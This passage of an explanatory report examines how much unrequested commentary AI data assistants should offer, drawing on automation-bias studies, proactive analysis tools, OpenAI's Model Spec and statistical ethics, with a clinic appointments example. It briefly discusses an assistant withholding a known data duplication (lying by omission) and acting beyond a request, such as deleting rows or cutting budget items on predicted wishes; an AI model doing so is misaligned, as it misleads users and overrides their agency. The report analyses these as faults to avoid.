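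There is less direct evidence that fluent writing persuades people. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* states that fluent explanations make a language model's output more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### Judging before seeing the advice

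If people anchor on a machine's opinion, having them form their own first might help. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 radiologists at a pet healthcare company, who each reviewed 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's output and could revise their findings.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment before seeing it. Judging first took no extra time. It had little effect on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those closely either way.

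Judging first made the radiologists resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who judged first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96% for the others. Since the AI was usually right, and more accurate than the radiologists, judging first brought no overall gain. Those who judged first also revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, and they found the AI less useful.

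Other evidence on whether the doctor or the AI should answer first is mixed. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors answered first, and they still gave up 17 right answers when the AI was wrong.

Volunteered remarks also present a practical difficulty, because the manager asked which month had the most missed appointments and has no opinion about April to record. The assistant could show the monthly rates and ask what the manager makes of them before giving its own explanation. That might be sensible before the clinic signs a contract for more reminders, but it would be an irritating reply to a simple question.

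### Making people work for the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick judgments and push people to think. People saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75% of the time. In one design, people decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

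When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% with the ordinary designs to 27% with the forcing designs, but people with no AI found it in 49% of the same meals. Over all meals, people did no better with the forcing designs (57% correct) than with the ordinary ones (56%), though both groups did better than people with no AI (42%).

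People found the forcing designs more complex. Across designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer who picks a design by user ratings may pick one that encourages overreliance. When the AI was wrong on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

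An assistant that asks "Would you like me to look at what changed in April?" works much like the button, because it lets the manager decide whether to hear an explanation. The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, which mildly supports asking, though they might have missed a modest difference. An offer that mentions the reminders differs from the button because it hints at the answer.

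A simpler approach is to tell people about the bias. Skitka tried this in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six false prompts, while those who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59. Students who were told only that they must verify every prompt followed 3.31, which was not significantly better than ordinary training. Working in pairs had no detectable effect. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt, a reminder similar to the small print in many chatbots that advises users to check the answer.

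None of these measures reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because an instruction to check the computer's output doesn't help when the computer has produced none.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Changing the wording of a volunteered remark is the easiest remedy, because it needs no new interface. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For some of these people, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", while for others, half began with general doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...".

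| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") reduced agreement with the AI and brought accuracy almost back to the level of people who had no AI. It also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason not to adopt this wording. General doubt ("it's not clear") had smaller, statistically insignificant effects on agreement and accuracy. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person doubt works better.

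The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt carried no information about which answers were wrong. It still made people more accurate because they followed the AI less, and following this AI was no better than tossing a coin. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, random doubt would probably do more harm than good.

Expressions of doubt should be more useful when they match the model's real uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect by selecting the cases in their existing results where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at estimating the AI's accuracy and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, probably because few of them knew the subjects well enough to find a better answer. So a manager who learns that the assistant is unsure about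 April also needs some way to find out more.

### Rewriting the clinic explanation

The assistant's original explanation puts a fact and a guess into one confident sentence:

> The missed rate fell from 18% to 14% because the clinic began sending text reminders in April.

A better version gives the observation, then the inference, then a way to check it:

> The missed rate was 18% in January to March and 14% from April. I'm not sure why it fell. Text reminders began in April, but other things may have changed then too. You could check by comparing each site's missed rate before and after April. If neither rate fell, the reminders probably didn't make patients at either site more reliable.

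Saying "I'm not sure" has the most direct support, from the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues. It will keep working only if the assistant leaves it out when it is sure, because a manager who sees the phrase before every remark will learn to skip it.

The suggested check has some indirect support. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people in the first-person group did their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't, so expressing doubt can prompt people to check. But Skitka's "Verify" prompts had no effect. The suggested check is more specific than "Verify", and a manager with a column for each site could do it in a few minutes. That ought to help, although none of these experiments tested it.

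They also did not test whether separating an observation from an inference changes what readers believe. The case for separating them is mostly common sense. If the two rates and the suggestion about the reminders are in separate sentences, the manager can accept the rates and reject the suggestion, which is hard to do when one sentence contains both.

The new version is also more than three times as long as the old one, and longer explanations made people more confident even when the wording expressed doubt. If space is short, the first two sentences are enough.

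### Advice that nobody expected

Most of the people in these experiments expected advice. The students in the simulator didn't request each prompt, but they knew the computer would give them prompts. The doctors had to produce a diagnosis and knew the AI would suggest one. The clinic manager asked only for a month and was given a cause, so applying these results to the manager is an inference.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the closest test. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask, unprompted. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of these consultations, compared with 62.3% without the display.

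When doctors could see the AI's suggestions and the main one was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations. The researchers also ran the AI in consultations where doctors could not see its suggestions, and there the doctor's diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time. Much of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred without the display, because a misleading case can lead a doctor and an AI to the same wrong diagnosis. The remaining 17 percentage points are consistent with automation bias, but with so few consultations the difference could be due to chance. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the AI.

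Some older medical devices also provide interpretations without a request each time. Many electrocardiographs, for example, automatically print a suggested diagnosis on the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. It also cites a study in which false alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors. Clinicians get used to such messages, though, so even these are not entirely unexpected.

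Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts what they already think. This resistance may protect a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis. It probably gives less protection to a manager who had never thought about April, because the assistant's explanation doesn't contradict anything the manager believes.

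## What users gain from unrequested help with data, and what they object to

Studies of unrequested help with data have mostly measured whether people liked it, whether they used it, and how many findings they reported with it. A wrong explanation could do well on all three measures. Few of these studies checked whether people's conclusions were true.

### What readers say they want

Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank descriptions of charts by usefulness, and let them decide what "useful" meant. Each of the 15 charts had four descriptions, one for each level of content, shown unlabelled and in random order.

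| Level of content | Sighted readers | Blind readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construction | Less useful | Less useful |
| 2. Statistics | Less useful | More useful |
| 3. Visible trends | More useful | More useful |
| 4. Outside context | More useful | Less useful |

The type, topic and difficulty of the chart made no significant difference to these rankings. In their comments, 19 of the 30 blind readers (63%) said that descriptions should leave out subjective interpretation and context. One wanted "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates". But 37 of the 90 sighted readers (41%) wanted interpretation, such as a story or a deeper insight, and only four said that descriptions should exclude outside context.

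Blind readers want less interpretation of a chart than sighted readers do. A sighted reader can check an interpretation against the chart, and gains little from being told which bar is highest because that is already visible. A blind reader who gets only an interpretation has no data to check it against. One blind reader asked for "time and space to interpret the numbers for myself" before reading any analysis, which leaves room for analysis after the numbers.

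The ranking task may also have made blind readers look more hostile to context than they are. Each description contained only one level, so ranking context highly meant ranking statistics or trends lower. When asked what would help most, 12 of the 30 blind readers said a combination of levels. The researchers also found the blind readers through friends and Twitter and the sighted ones through a paid survey site, so the groups differed in more than sight.

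The clinic manager is sighted, but if they read only the assistant's reply, they can check it no better than a blind reader can check a description. If they also like stories, as the sighted readers did, they will welcome the explanation about text reminders and find it hard to check.

The rankings don't show which descriptions left readers better informed. One Level 4 description said that people in poorer countries live shorter lives probably because of factors such as access to healthcare. That is plausible, but nothing in the chart supports it. In the annotation experiment by Stokes and colleagues, readers also rarely came up with outside context unless the text supplied it. Sighted readers therefore highly value the kind of remark they are least able to confirm from the chart.

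### More findings, but are they true?

Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive VA*, began by watching people struggle. Ten postgraduates spent 15 minutes with a set of linked charts and messages about a city, looking for public safety events such as fires and shootings. The researchers identified 105 problems that called for help:

- 53 were difficulties in understanding the data.
- 29 were incomplete, wrong or contradictory findings.
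- 23 were difficulties with the software.

People often failed to notice their own errors. They can't ask for a correction to a mistake they don't know about, which is a good reason for an assistant to point it out unasked.

The researchers then built an assistant that offers help when the user pauses for longer than a set time, initially three seconds, or keeps repeating the same actions. It also compares the user's notes with the data. For instance, when an analyst wrote that a fire began at 18:45, the assistant pointed out that the first messages about the fire came at 18:42.

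Ten people then did the original task with the assistant's help.

| | Earlier group, no assistant | Later group, with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Events reported per person | About 2 | About 4 |
| Details reported per person | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 95% |

These differences are large, but the comparison is weak because the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the later study had no group working without the assistant. The later group may have been better analysts or had a better introduction to the software.

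Some of the extra findings also came from the assistant. On average, people put eight of its suggestions into their notes and wrote about five more notes themselves. Who found what doesn't matter if the aim is a fuller report, but the results don't show that people understood the data better or would have rejected a wrong suggestion.

*A Pragmatics-based Approach to Proactive Digital Assistants for Data Exploration* (Tabalba, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison because everyone used both versions of the assistant. One version drew charts only on request, while the other also drew a chart when it heard someone state a finding. Twelve pairs explored Hawaiian climate data for 30 minutes with each version, looking for good sites for farming or for wind and solar power.

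In an earlier version of the paper, Tabalba and colleagues reported that the pairs made an average of 32 "discoveries" per session with the version that showed unrequested charts and 16 with the other. Eleven of the twelve pairs made more discoveries with the unrequested charts. The pairs also talked more with them, but that explains only part of the difference, because discoveries made up about 12% of what they said with the unrequested charts and 7% without.

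However, a discovery was any remark that expressed a finding, insight or decision about the data, such as "I feel like station 20 should be a good pick." The researcher who labelled the remarks didn't know which version each came from, which prevents one kind of bias, but nobody checked whether the remarks were true. If a quarter were false with either version, the volunteered charts would have raised true discoveries from 12 to 24 and false ones from 4 to 8. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people do with the false ones.

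In one clear case, a chart that the assistant volunteered corrected a mistake. A pair misread a box plot and concluded that the island of Kauai had no rain. The assistant then drew a scatter plot of the same data, which showed rainfall, and the pair looked again and changed their minds. The assistant hadn't told them that they were wrong or offered an explanation.

People made more discoveries with the volunteered charts, but 15 of the 24 preferred the version that waited for requests. This result is less clear than it looks because 21 of the 24 preferred whichever version they used second. That included all 12 who began with the volunteered charts and 9 of the 12 who began with the other version. They may have been more comfortable by then with the software, the data and each other.

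### Correcting a misreading or interpreting the data

People can welcome one kind of unrequested remark and object to another, so an overall acceptance rate doesn't show which kinds they want. In the first study by Khan and colleagues, 14 people exploring a dashboard on fatal police use of force received 70 unrequested interventions from a researcher posing as the AI. They took up 38 of them, or 54%. But this count includes help with finding a view or clearing a filter, which involves no interpretation, and it doesn't measure whether the messages were correct.

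The researchers used these interventions to design SpotMe, a working assistant for the same dashboard. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe sends a language model the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech and clicks. The model then follows these steps:

1. Describe what the user is doing and seems to want.
2. Think of one specific contribution. If there isn't one, stay silent.
3. Judge the strength of the evidence, the benefit of the contribution, the consequence of silence, and the consequence of speaking if the contribution is wrong or unwanted.
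4. Decide whether to step in.
5. If so, ask first when a brief question could settle an uncertainty that matters. Help directly when the evidence is already good enough.
6. Apply any limits the user has set.

This is much like the expected-utility rule but uses written judgments instead of numbers. It works well for a misreading, such as the 70% that should have been 35%. The evidence is on the screen and the person can quickly check the correction, so SpotMe gives the right figure without asking.

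An explanation is harder. If the manager accepts an offer to explain the April fall, the assistant knows the manager wants an explanation but still doesn't know whether the reminders caused the fall, and it shouldn't guess.

In the second study, 16 people tried SpotMe and could switch off particular kinds of help. Most left everything on. One turned off interpretation because it felt "kind of risky" for an AI to tell them what to think about patterns. Another kept it on but called it a "double-edged sword" because a suggestion to look at a particular state could create an agenda. Two people out of 16 is weak evidence, and data on police killings may make people warier of interpretation than data on missed appointments would. But their worry resembles the blind readers' objection to presumptions. It applies more to the reminder explanation than to the repeated week in March.

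The assistant built by Zhao and colleagues also had more trouble with relationships than with simpler findings. In a separate test, two data analysts scored how fully it completed 100 tasks, and it averaged 4.4 out of 5 overall but 3.7 on tasks about correlation. It ran on DeepSeek-V3, which is now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. Still, an assistant that is good at checking a time or a total may be less reliable at describing how two things are related.

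### Help at the wrong moment

Some users objected to being distracted, regardless of whether the help was correct. One person in the climate study said that the volunteered charts "broke our train of thought", and another described being bombarded with irrelevant ones. A SpotMe user felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when SpotMe responded to a half-formed thought. Yet 13 of the 16 SpotMe users agreed that it generally stepped in at appropriate moments, so people can be satisfied overall and still be bothered by some interruptions.

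The timing of suggestions matters to professional analysts too. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) gave 13 practising analysts a dataset about football referees and asked whether players' skin tone affects referees' decisions, a question 29 teams had already studied. A hidden researcher, helped by language models, sent the analysts suggestions as they worked. One possible suggestion was to control for players' ages. How helpful the analysts found a suggestion depended on when it arrived and on their own knowledge of statistics and the subject.

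The analysts also wanted to finish quickly, while the assistant's suggestions encouraged a slower, more thorough analysis. Similarly, the clinic manager who wants the name of a month may be annoyed if the assistant raises three things worth checking, even if all three are real.

But Gu and colleagues also explain that waiting for a request isn't enough, because analysts are often unaware of the choices they are making and so don't know what to ask about. A manager who has never heard of Simpson's paradox won't ask for the missed rate at each site. The assistant could say "It may be worth comparing the two sites separately", which suggests a method and leaves the conclusion open. The suggestion can still influence the conclusion, because the manager will look at the sites and probably nothing else, but the manager will at least have seen the numbers.

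Most complaints about interruption don't apply directly to a chat. SpotMe and the climate assistant followed people as they worked and could interrupt at any time. The clinic's assistant replies after the manager asks a question, so it can't interrupt a thought in the same way. But adding unrequested material can make the answer hard to find. In the climate study, one pair had trouble telling which charts they had asked for and which the assistant had volunteered.

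Huang and Narechania (2026), in *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web*, suggest a way to separate the two. Their browser extension, WebSeek, helps people collect and analyse data from web pages. Small suggestions that speed up the current step, such as filling in the rest of a column, appear where the user is working. Larger ones that propose a new direction, such as making a chart, usually appear in a side panel. In a chat, the assistant could similarly put the April pattern under a separate heading below the answer.

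Fifteen people used WebSeek to check a news story and research a product. They found its help reliable, whether or not they had asked for it, but still considered it essential that they could work on the data directly. Their impression doesn't establish that the help was reliable. Their wish to handle the data is informative, though, because people who can sort and edit a table themselves can test the assistant's claims.

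An assistant could try to learn how much help to give from what users ignore. Khan and colleagues describe a programming assistant, Codellaborator, that adjusts how often it steps in this way. But users ignore suggestions for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues' assistant offered an average of 13.5 suggestions per person during exploration, and people acted on 8.5. The researchers warn against counting the rest as mistakes, because busy users often didn't notice them. If the clinic manager overlooks a data warning at the bottom of a long reply, an assistant that learns from this may stop giving warnings when it should have put the warning first.

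### Letting users set the amount

When people can choose how much help they get, many choose a lot. Zhao and colleagues gave ten users a slider to set the length of the pause that triggers an offer of help. Six shortened it from three seconds to one, which meant more frequent offers. One of the six later changed it back, once they had settled on a strategy and wanted less intervention.

SpotMe lets users limit how much it may do without a request. Under "Assist" it can help directly, ask first or stay silent. Under "Ask" it can't help without asking first, and under "Silence" it waits for the user. At the end of the second study, seven people chose Assist, four chose Ask and two chose Silence. The other three said their choice would depend on the situation.

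One participant who chose Assist thought that answering a question each time would be "tedious and annoying" and preferred to ignore unwanted help. People who chose Ask wanted to finish their own thinking first. Participants were imagining future use at the end of a 90-minute session on a researcher's computer, and they might choose differently after a month of real work.

Familiarity also mattered, though the studies don't agree on how. Two SpotMe users wanted direct help with an unfamiliar subject or dashboard and would switch to Ask once they knew it better. Similarly, the slider user wanted less help after finding a strategy. But in the climate study, nobody who began with the volunteered charts preferred them, and some said they were too much at first. Those pairs did make their first explicit request sooner, after about 50 seconds on average, compared with about 106 seconds for pairs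 who began with the quieter version.

The assistants offered different things, which may explain the disagreement. SpotMe could help a beginner find a button or understand a label, while the climate assistant gave beginners more charts to read as they learned the software and talked to a partner. A new user may want a lot of help with the tool but very little extra data, and can't choose that combination with a single setting for "more help" or "less help".

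Users can also find it hard to choose a setting without knowing what they would miss. SpotMe keeps a record of selected moments when it stayed silent, with its reasons, and all 16 people agreed that seeing these helped them understand how it made decisions. They didn't always agree with the decisions. One person thought a silence was a mistake and wanted to tell SpotMe, "Don't stay silent next time." Another had wanted confirmation of a completed step but, on reflection, thought it was good not to be "spoon fed". This person later switched from Assist to Ask, partly because the record would still show what SpotMe had considered.

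A chat assistant could offer something similar by putting the remarks it left out of its answer in a collapsed list below the answer. The manager could open the list after reading the answer. This would also reduce the risk that an offer plants an idea, as long as the list's label doesn't mention the reminders. None of these studies tested such a list. A manager might never open it, so it would be a poor place for a serious data warning.

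SpotMe's ceiling has a similar problem because it applies to every kind of help. Under Silence, SpotMe would withhold the correction from 70% to 35% as well as any interpretation. One person who preferred Silence asked for an exception if they were "completely misinterpreting the data", but the ceiling couldn't allow one.

The same exception makes sense at the clinic. A manager who tells the assistant "just answer the question" can reasonably expect no remarks about the April fall, its cause or what to do next. But the manager still wants the right month, so the assistant should say that it removed a repeated week from March.

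## What published rules tell assistants to volunteer

Most people never adjust how much an assistant volunteers, so they get the developer's default. OpenAI publishes its defaults in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but says they don't yet fully do so. The Spec's rules are general, but several apply directly to the clinic's table.

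### Helping without overstepping

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" among the model's default behaviors. Other defaults were to express uncertainty, to be thorough but efficient, and not to try to change anyone's mind. None of these phrases specifies what counts as overstepping.

OpenAI (2025) gives a more informative example in the October 2025 version. Someone asks the assistant to add type labels to a short program that finds the smallest number in a list. The program starts its search from zero, so if every number is positive, it wrongly returns zero. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels and point out the error without fixing it. If a developer has asked for nothing but the code, the assistant should add the labels and not mention the error.

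Similarly, if the clinic manager asks the assistant to reformat the table, it should keep both copies of the March week and mention the repetition. If the clinic's scheduling software asks for the worst month and accepts only a month's name, the Spec tells the assistant to give the best answer that fits the format, which is "January". That is correct, but anyone who later counts the rows will get March and won't know why the answers differ.

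The same version includes a rule against lying by omission, which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant that notices the repeated week and still answers "March, with 214" breaks this rule. If it doesn't notice, it has made an ordinary error, which a separate rule covers.

Both rules are "user-level", so only an explicit instruction can override them, while context alone can override the weaker rules, called guidelines. A manager who says "just answer the question" has probably ruled out remarks about wider goals, which are covered by a guideline, but hasn't asked for a misleading answer.

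OpenAI doesn't want assistants to mention every fault, though. In one example, a user says that Massachusetts is their favorite state, and the assistant should not reply that it is technically a commonwealth. A misspelled doctor's name in the clinic's table is similar if the manager only wants to know the worst month.

### The user's wider goals

According to the October 2025 version, the assistant should usually just help with the task. If the conversation seems headed somewhere that conflicts with the user's broader, long-term goals, the assistant should say so briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision.

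A manager who asks for the worst month isn't proposing any particular action. But suppose the manager then writes, "The reminders clearly worked, so draft an order for twice as many." If the assistant knows that the fall came from bookings moving to site B, it should say so. If the manager still wants the order, the assistant should draft it.

The example in the Spec is less brief than its rule calls for. A user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant remembers that the user is saving for a home. In the approved reply, the assistant discusses the savings and suggests alternatives instead of providing the letter right away. That may be reasonable before someone gives up a salary, but for the clinic's order, the assistant could put the warning and the draft in the same reply.

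The rules are stricter for actions than for remarks. If an action is logically necessary for the request, the assistant should say what it is doing but needn't wait for approval. If the request doesn't clearly imply the action, the assistant should ask first. So it can leave the second copy of the week out of its count, but it should ask before deleting those rows from the manager's file. OpenAI also warns that trivial questions waste people's time, and suggests stating an assumption the user can correct. For example, the assistant can write "I've assumed the second copy is a mistake."

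The Spec encourages follow-up questions in a text chat, such as whether the user would like more detail. In a spoken conversation, the assistant should typically answer a clear, discrete question without adding a follow-up. An offer to look into April would therefore be fine in a text chat but usually not in a spoken conversation.

### When to say "I'm not sure"

Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

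The ranking helps less than it seems to, because the assistant has to choose before it knows whether it is right. Suppose two managers value remarks about the text reminders differently. The first takes "I'm not sure" seriously, while the second tends to skip over it.

| Outcome | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 5 | 5 |
| Hedged and right | 4 | 4 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
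| Hedged and wrong | −3 | −9 |
| Confident and wrong | −10 | −10 |

Both columns follow OpenAI's order. If $p$ is the probability that the reminders caused the fall, a hedged remark is worth $7p - 3$ to the first manager and a confident one is worth $15p - 10$. The assistant should stay silent when $p$ is below about 0.43, hedge when it is between about 0.43 and 0.88, and be confident above that. For the second manager, a hedged remark is worth $13p - 9$ and is never the best choice, so the assistant should stay silent up to 0.67 and be confident above that. An assistant that thinks the explanation is as likely as not should mention it to the first manager, with a hedge, but not to the second.

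A less prominent rule applies more directly to the explanation. The assistant should leave out any nonessential detail it is uncertain about. The manager doesn't need a cause to know which month was worst, so the assistant shouldn't mention the reminders.

Taken literally, this rule can also exclude useful warnings. Suppose the assistant suspects that a week in August appears twice in the data, a duplication that couldn't change the answer. Under the rule, the assistant would omit the suspicion because it is uncertain and not essential, although weighing benefit against harm would favor mentioning it.

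OpenAI recommends expressing doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure", and advises against percentages unless someone asks for them. This fits the evidence fairly well. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Models' numerical confidence ratings are also often unreliable.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Deciding whether to volunteer a remark usually requires this kind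 of judgment, because the manager's instructions cover only the month.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the most relevant passage in his commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In this new text, OpenAI warns against two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, so it is least useful when something comes up that the user didn't anticipate. The other privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on that, which undermines the person's agency.

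The model, which the Spec now calls GPT, should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or "overlooked consequences". It can raise these when appropriate, for example before the user sends an angry email they might regret. But it shouldn't treat a decision it predicts the user would eventually make as one they have already made.

At the clinic, the assistant could point out that bookings moved between sites. It shouldn't cut reminders from a draft budget just because it predicts the manager would agree.

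The new version also seems a little more open to recommendations. The 2025 guideline applied when the conversation conflicted with the user's goals. In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should also check with the user when it sees a new opportunity they might want. This supports asking "Would you like ideas for reducing missed appointments?" but not telling the manager to buy more reminders.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. By default, the model should still approach questions objectively. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. If a manager hopefully asks "Did the reminders work?", the model shouldn't say yes just because the manager hopes they did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI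 rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

### Easy examples and hard cases

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. An answer is overdetermined when several principles each lead to it, so the example can't show which principle should take priority when they conflict.

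The repeated week in March would be an example of this kind. Accuracy, honesty and the manager's own interests all favor mentioning it. The reminders would be a better test, because the possible cause is relevant to the manager's spending but the assistant has little evidence for it. The angry email doesn't help much with that case, because it shows that GPT may ask someone to think again but not how sure GPT must be before it suggests a cause.

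Easy examples rule out gross misreadings of a principle. The older example about buggy code also shows how the right behavior depends on context, since the assistant should point out an error in one setting and say nothing about the same error in another. OpenAI could write a similar pair of examples for data analysis, keeping the table and the question fixed and varying only the strength of the evidence for the cause.

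### Microsoft's guidelines on timing and doubt

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed more than 150 published design recommendations into 18 guidelines. The researchers then had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 AI products. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and one was Eric Horvitz, who had created LookOut two decades earlier.

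Under one guideline, designers should time a service according to the user's current task and environment. Under another, they should show information relevant to that task. Under a third, a system that is unsure what the user wants should either ask or do less. LookOut's whole-week display was an example of doing less.

The assistant doesn't know why the manager wants the worst month. Under the third guideline, it should ask about the purpose or give only the answer, since the April pattern, its cause and any advice are useful only for some purposes. The data warning, however, is relevant whatever the purpose.

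However, this guideline covers only doubt about the user's goal, not about the facts. Under another of the 18 guidelines, designers should make clear how well the system performs. That could help the manager judge its explanations in general, but it wouldn't show whether this particular explanation is right.

### What people in similar jobs must disclose

People who describe charts for blind readers must decide how much to interpret. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, recommends giving a complex image a short label and a longer description of its essential information. For a chart, that includes the scales, values and trends a sighted reader can see. The DIAGRAM Center, a US group working on accessible teaching materials, tells describers to be objective and not to interpret or analyze the material, so that readers can form their own opinions.

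By these standards, a description of the clinic's chart should include the fall in April but not the reminders. The blind readers Lundgard and Satyanarayan surveyed had similar preferences. Mentioning the fall isn't really volunteering, though, because someone who asks for a description is asking for everything important in the chart. The guidance doesn't cover faults in the underlying data, which a describer may never see, but it does cover the axis. A reader who learns that the axis starts at 12% can work out that the bars exaggerate the fall.

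Under the American Statistical Association's ethical guidelines, revised in 2022, statisticians should disclose known or suspected limitations, defects and biases in their data or methods, and explain how these might affect their conclusions and recommendations. That clearly includes the repeated week, even if the statistician only suspects it is a copy.

The 2018 edition also warned that picking out one significant result from many tests without disclosing the rest is highly misleading. An assistant held to this standard could still report that patients miss more of Dr Okafor's Tuesday appointments, but it would have to add that it had made 40 comparisons, so it would need a record of them.

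The association's guidelines don't forbid explanations or advice. A statistician can suggest that the reminders helped, as long as the limits of the evidence are clear.

### The clinic's four additions compared

The table applies these rules to the manager's original question. For chart descriptions, the example is a blind manager who asks for a description of the clinic's monthly chart.

| Addition | OpenAI, October 2025 | Microsoft | Chart descriptions | Statisticians |
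|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data warning: a week in March appears twice | Required | Allowed | Not addressed | Required |
| Pattern: the missed rate fell from April | Allowed | Discouraged until the purpose is clear | Required if the chart shows it | Allowed, with the number of comparisons |
| Explanation: the reminders caused the fall | Discouraged while uncertain | Discouraged until the purpose is clear | Discouraged | Allowed, with its limits |
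| Recommendation: send more reminders | Not addressed | Discouraged until the purpose is clear | Discouraged | Allowed, with its limits |

Some of these entries are judgments, because the rules were not written to fit this table. For instance, the recommendation counts as "not addressed" because the manager hasn't proposed anything that could conflict with a wider goal. Recommending more reminders also relies on an explanation that the assistant should leave out under the Spec.

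The rules are most consistent about the data warning. None discourages it, and the two that deal with the accuracy of an analysis require it. They differ on whether to mention the pattern, mainly because they are written for different requests. Describing a whole chart for a blind reader includes giving the trend, but that would be an unrequested addition for a manager who wants one month's figure.

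The disagreement about explanations and recommendations is harder to resolve. An assistant following OpenAI's 2025 rule would leave out an uncertain cause, while the statisticians' rule allows one if the assistant states its limits. The 2026 revision could support either approach, since a possible cause might count as an overlooked consideration or as an unsupported guess. None of the rules specifies how probable an explanation must be before an assistant offers it unasked.

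An assistant can still answer the manager's question in a way that fits all the rules: "It was January, with 190, once I took out the repeated week in March. What do you need this for?" If the manager is planning next year's staffing, the April pattern becomes relevant under every set of rules, but the assistant has to decide whether to mention the reminders.

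## How to train an assistant to volunteer the right amount

Writing down a rule doesn't make an assistant follow it, so developers shape what it volunteers mainly through training. One common method, preference training, can teach it to add the explanation about text reminders without teaching it to look for the repeated week. Newer methods reward accuracy or useful initiative more directly, but researchers have tried few of them on data analysis.

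### How preference training works

Preference training starts with a model that can already answer questions. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the usual steps:

1. People or other AI models compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a score $R$, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other.
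3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The formula behind step 2 is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

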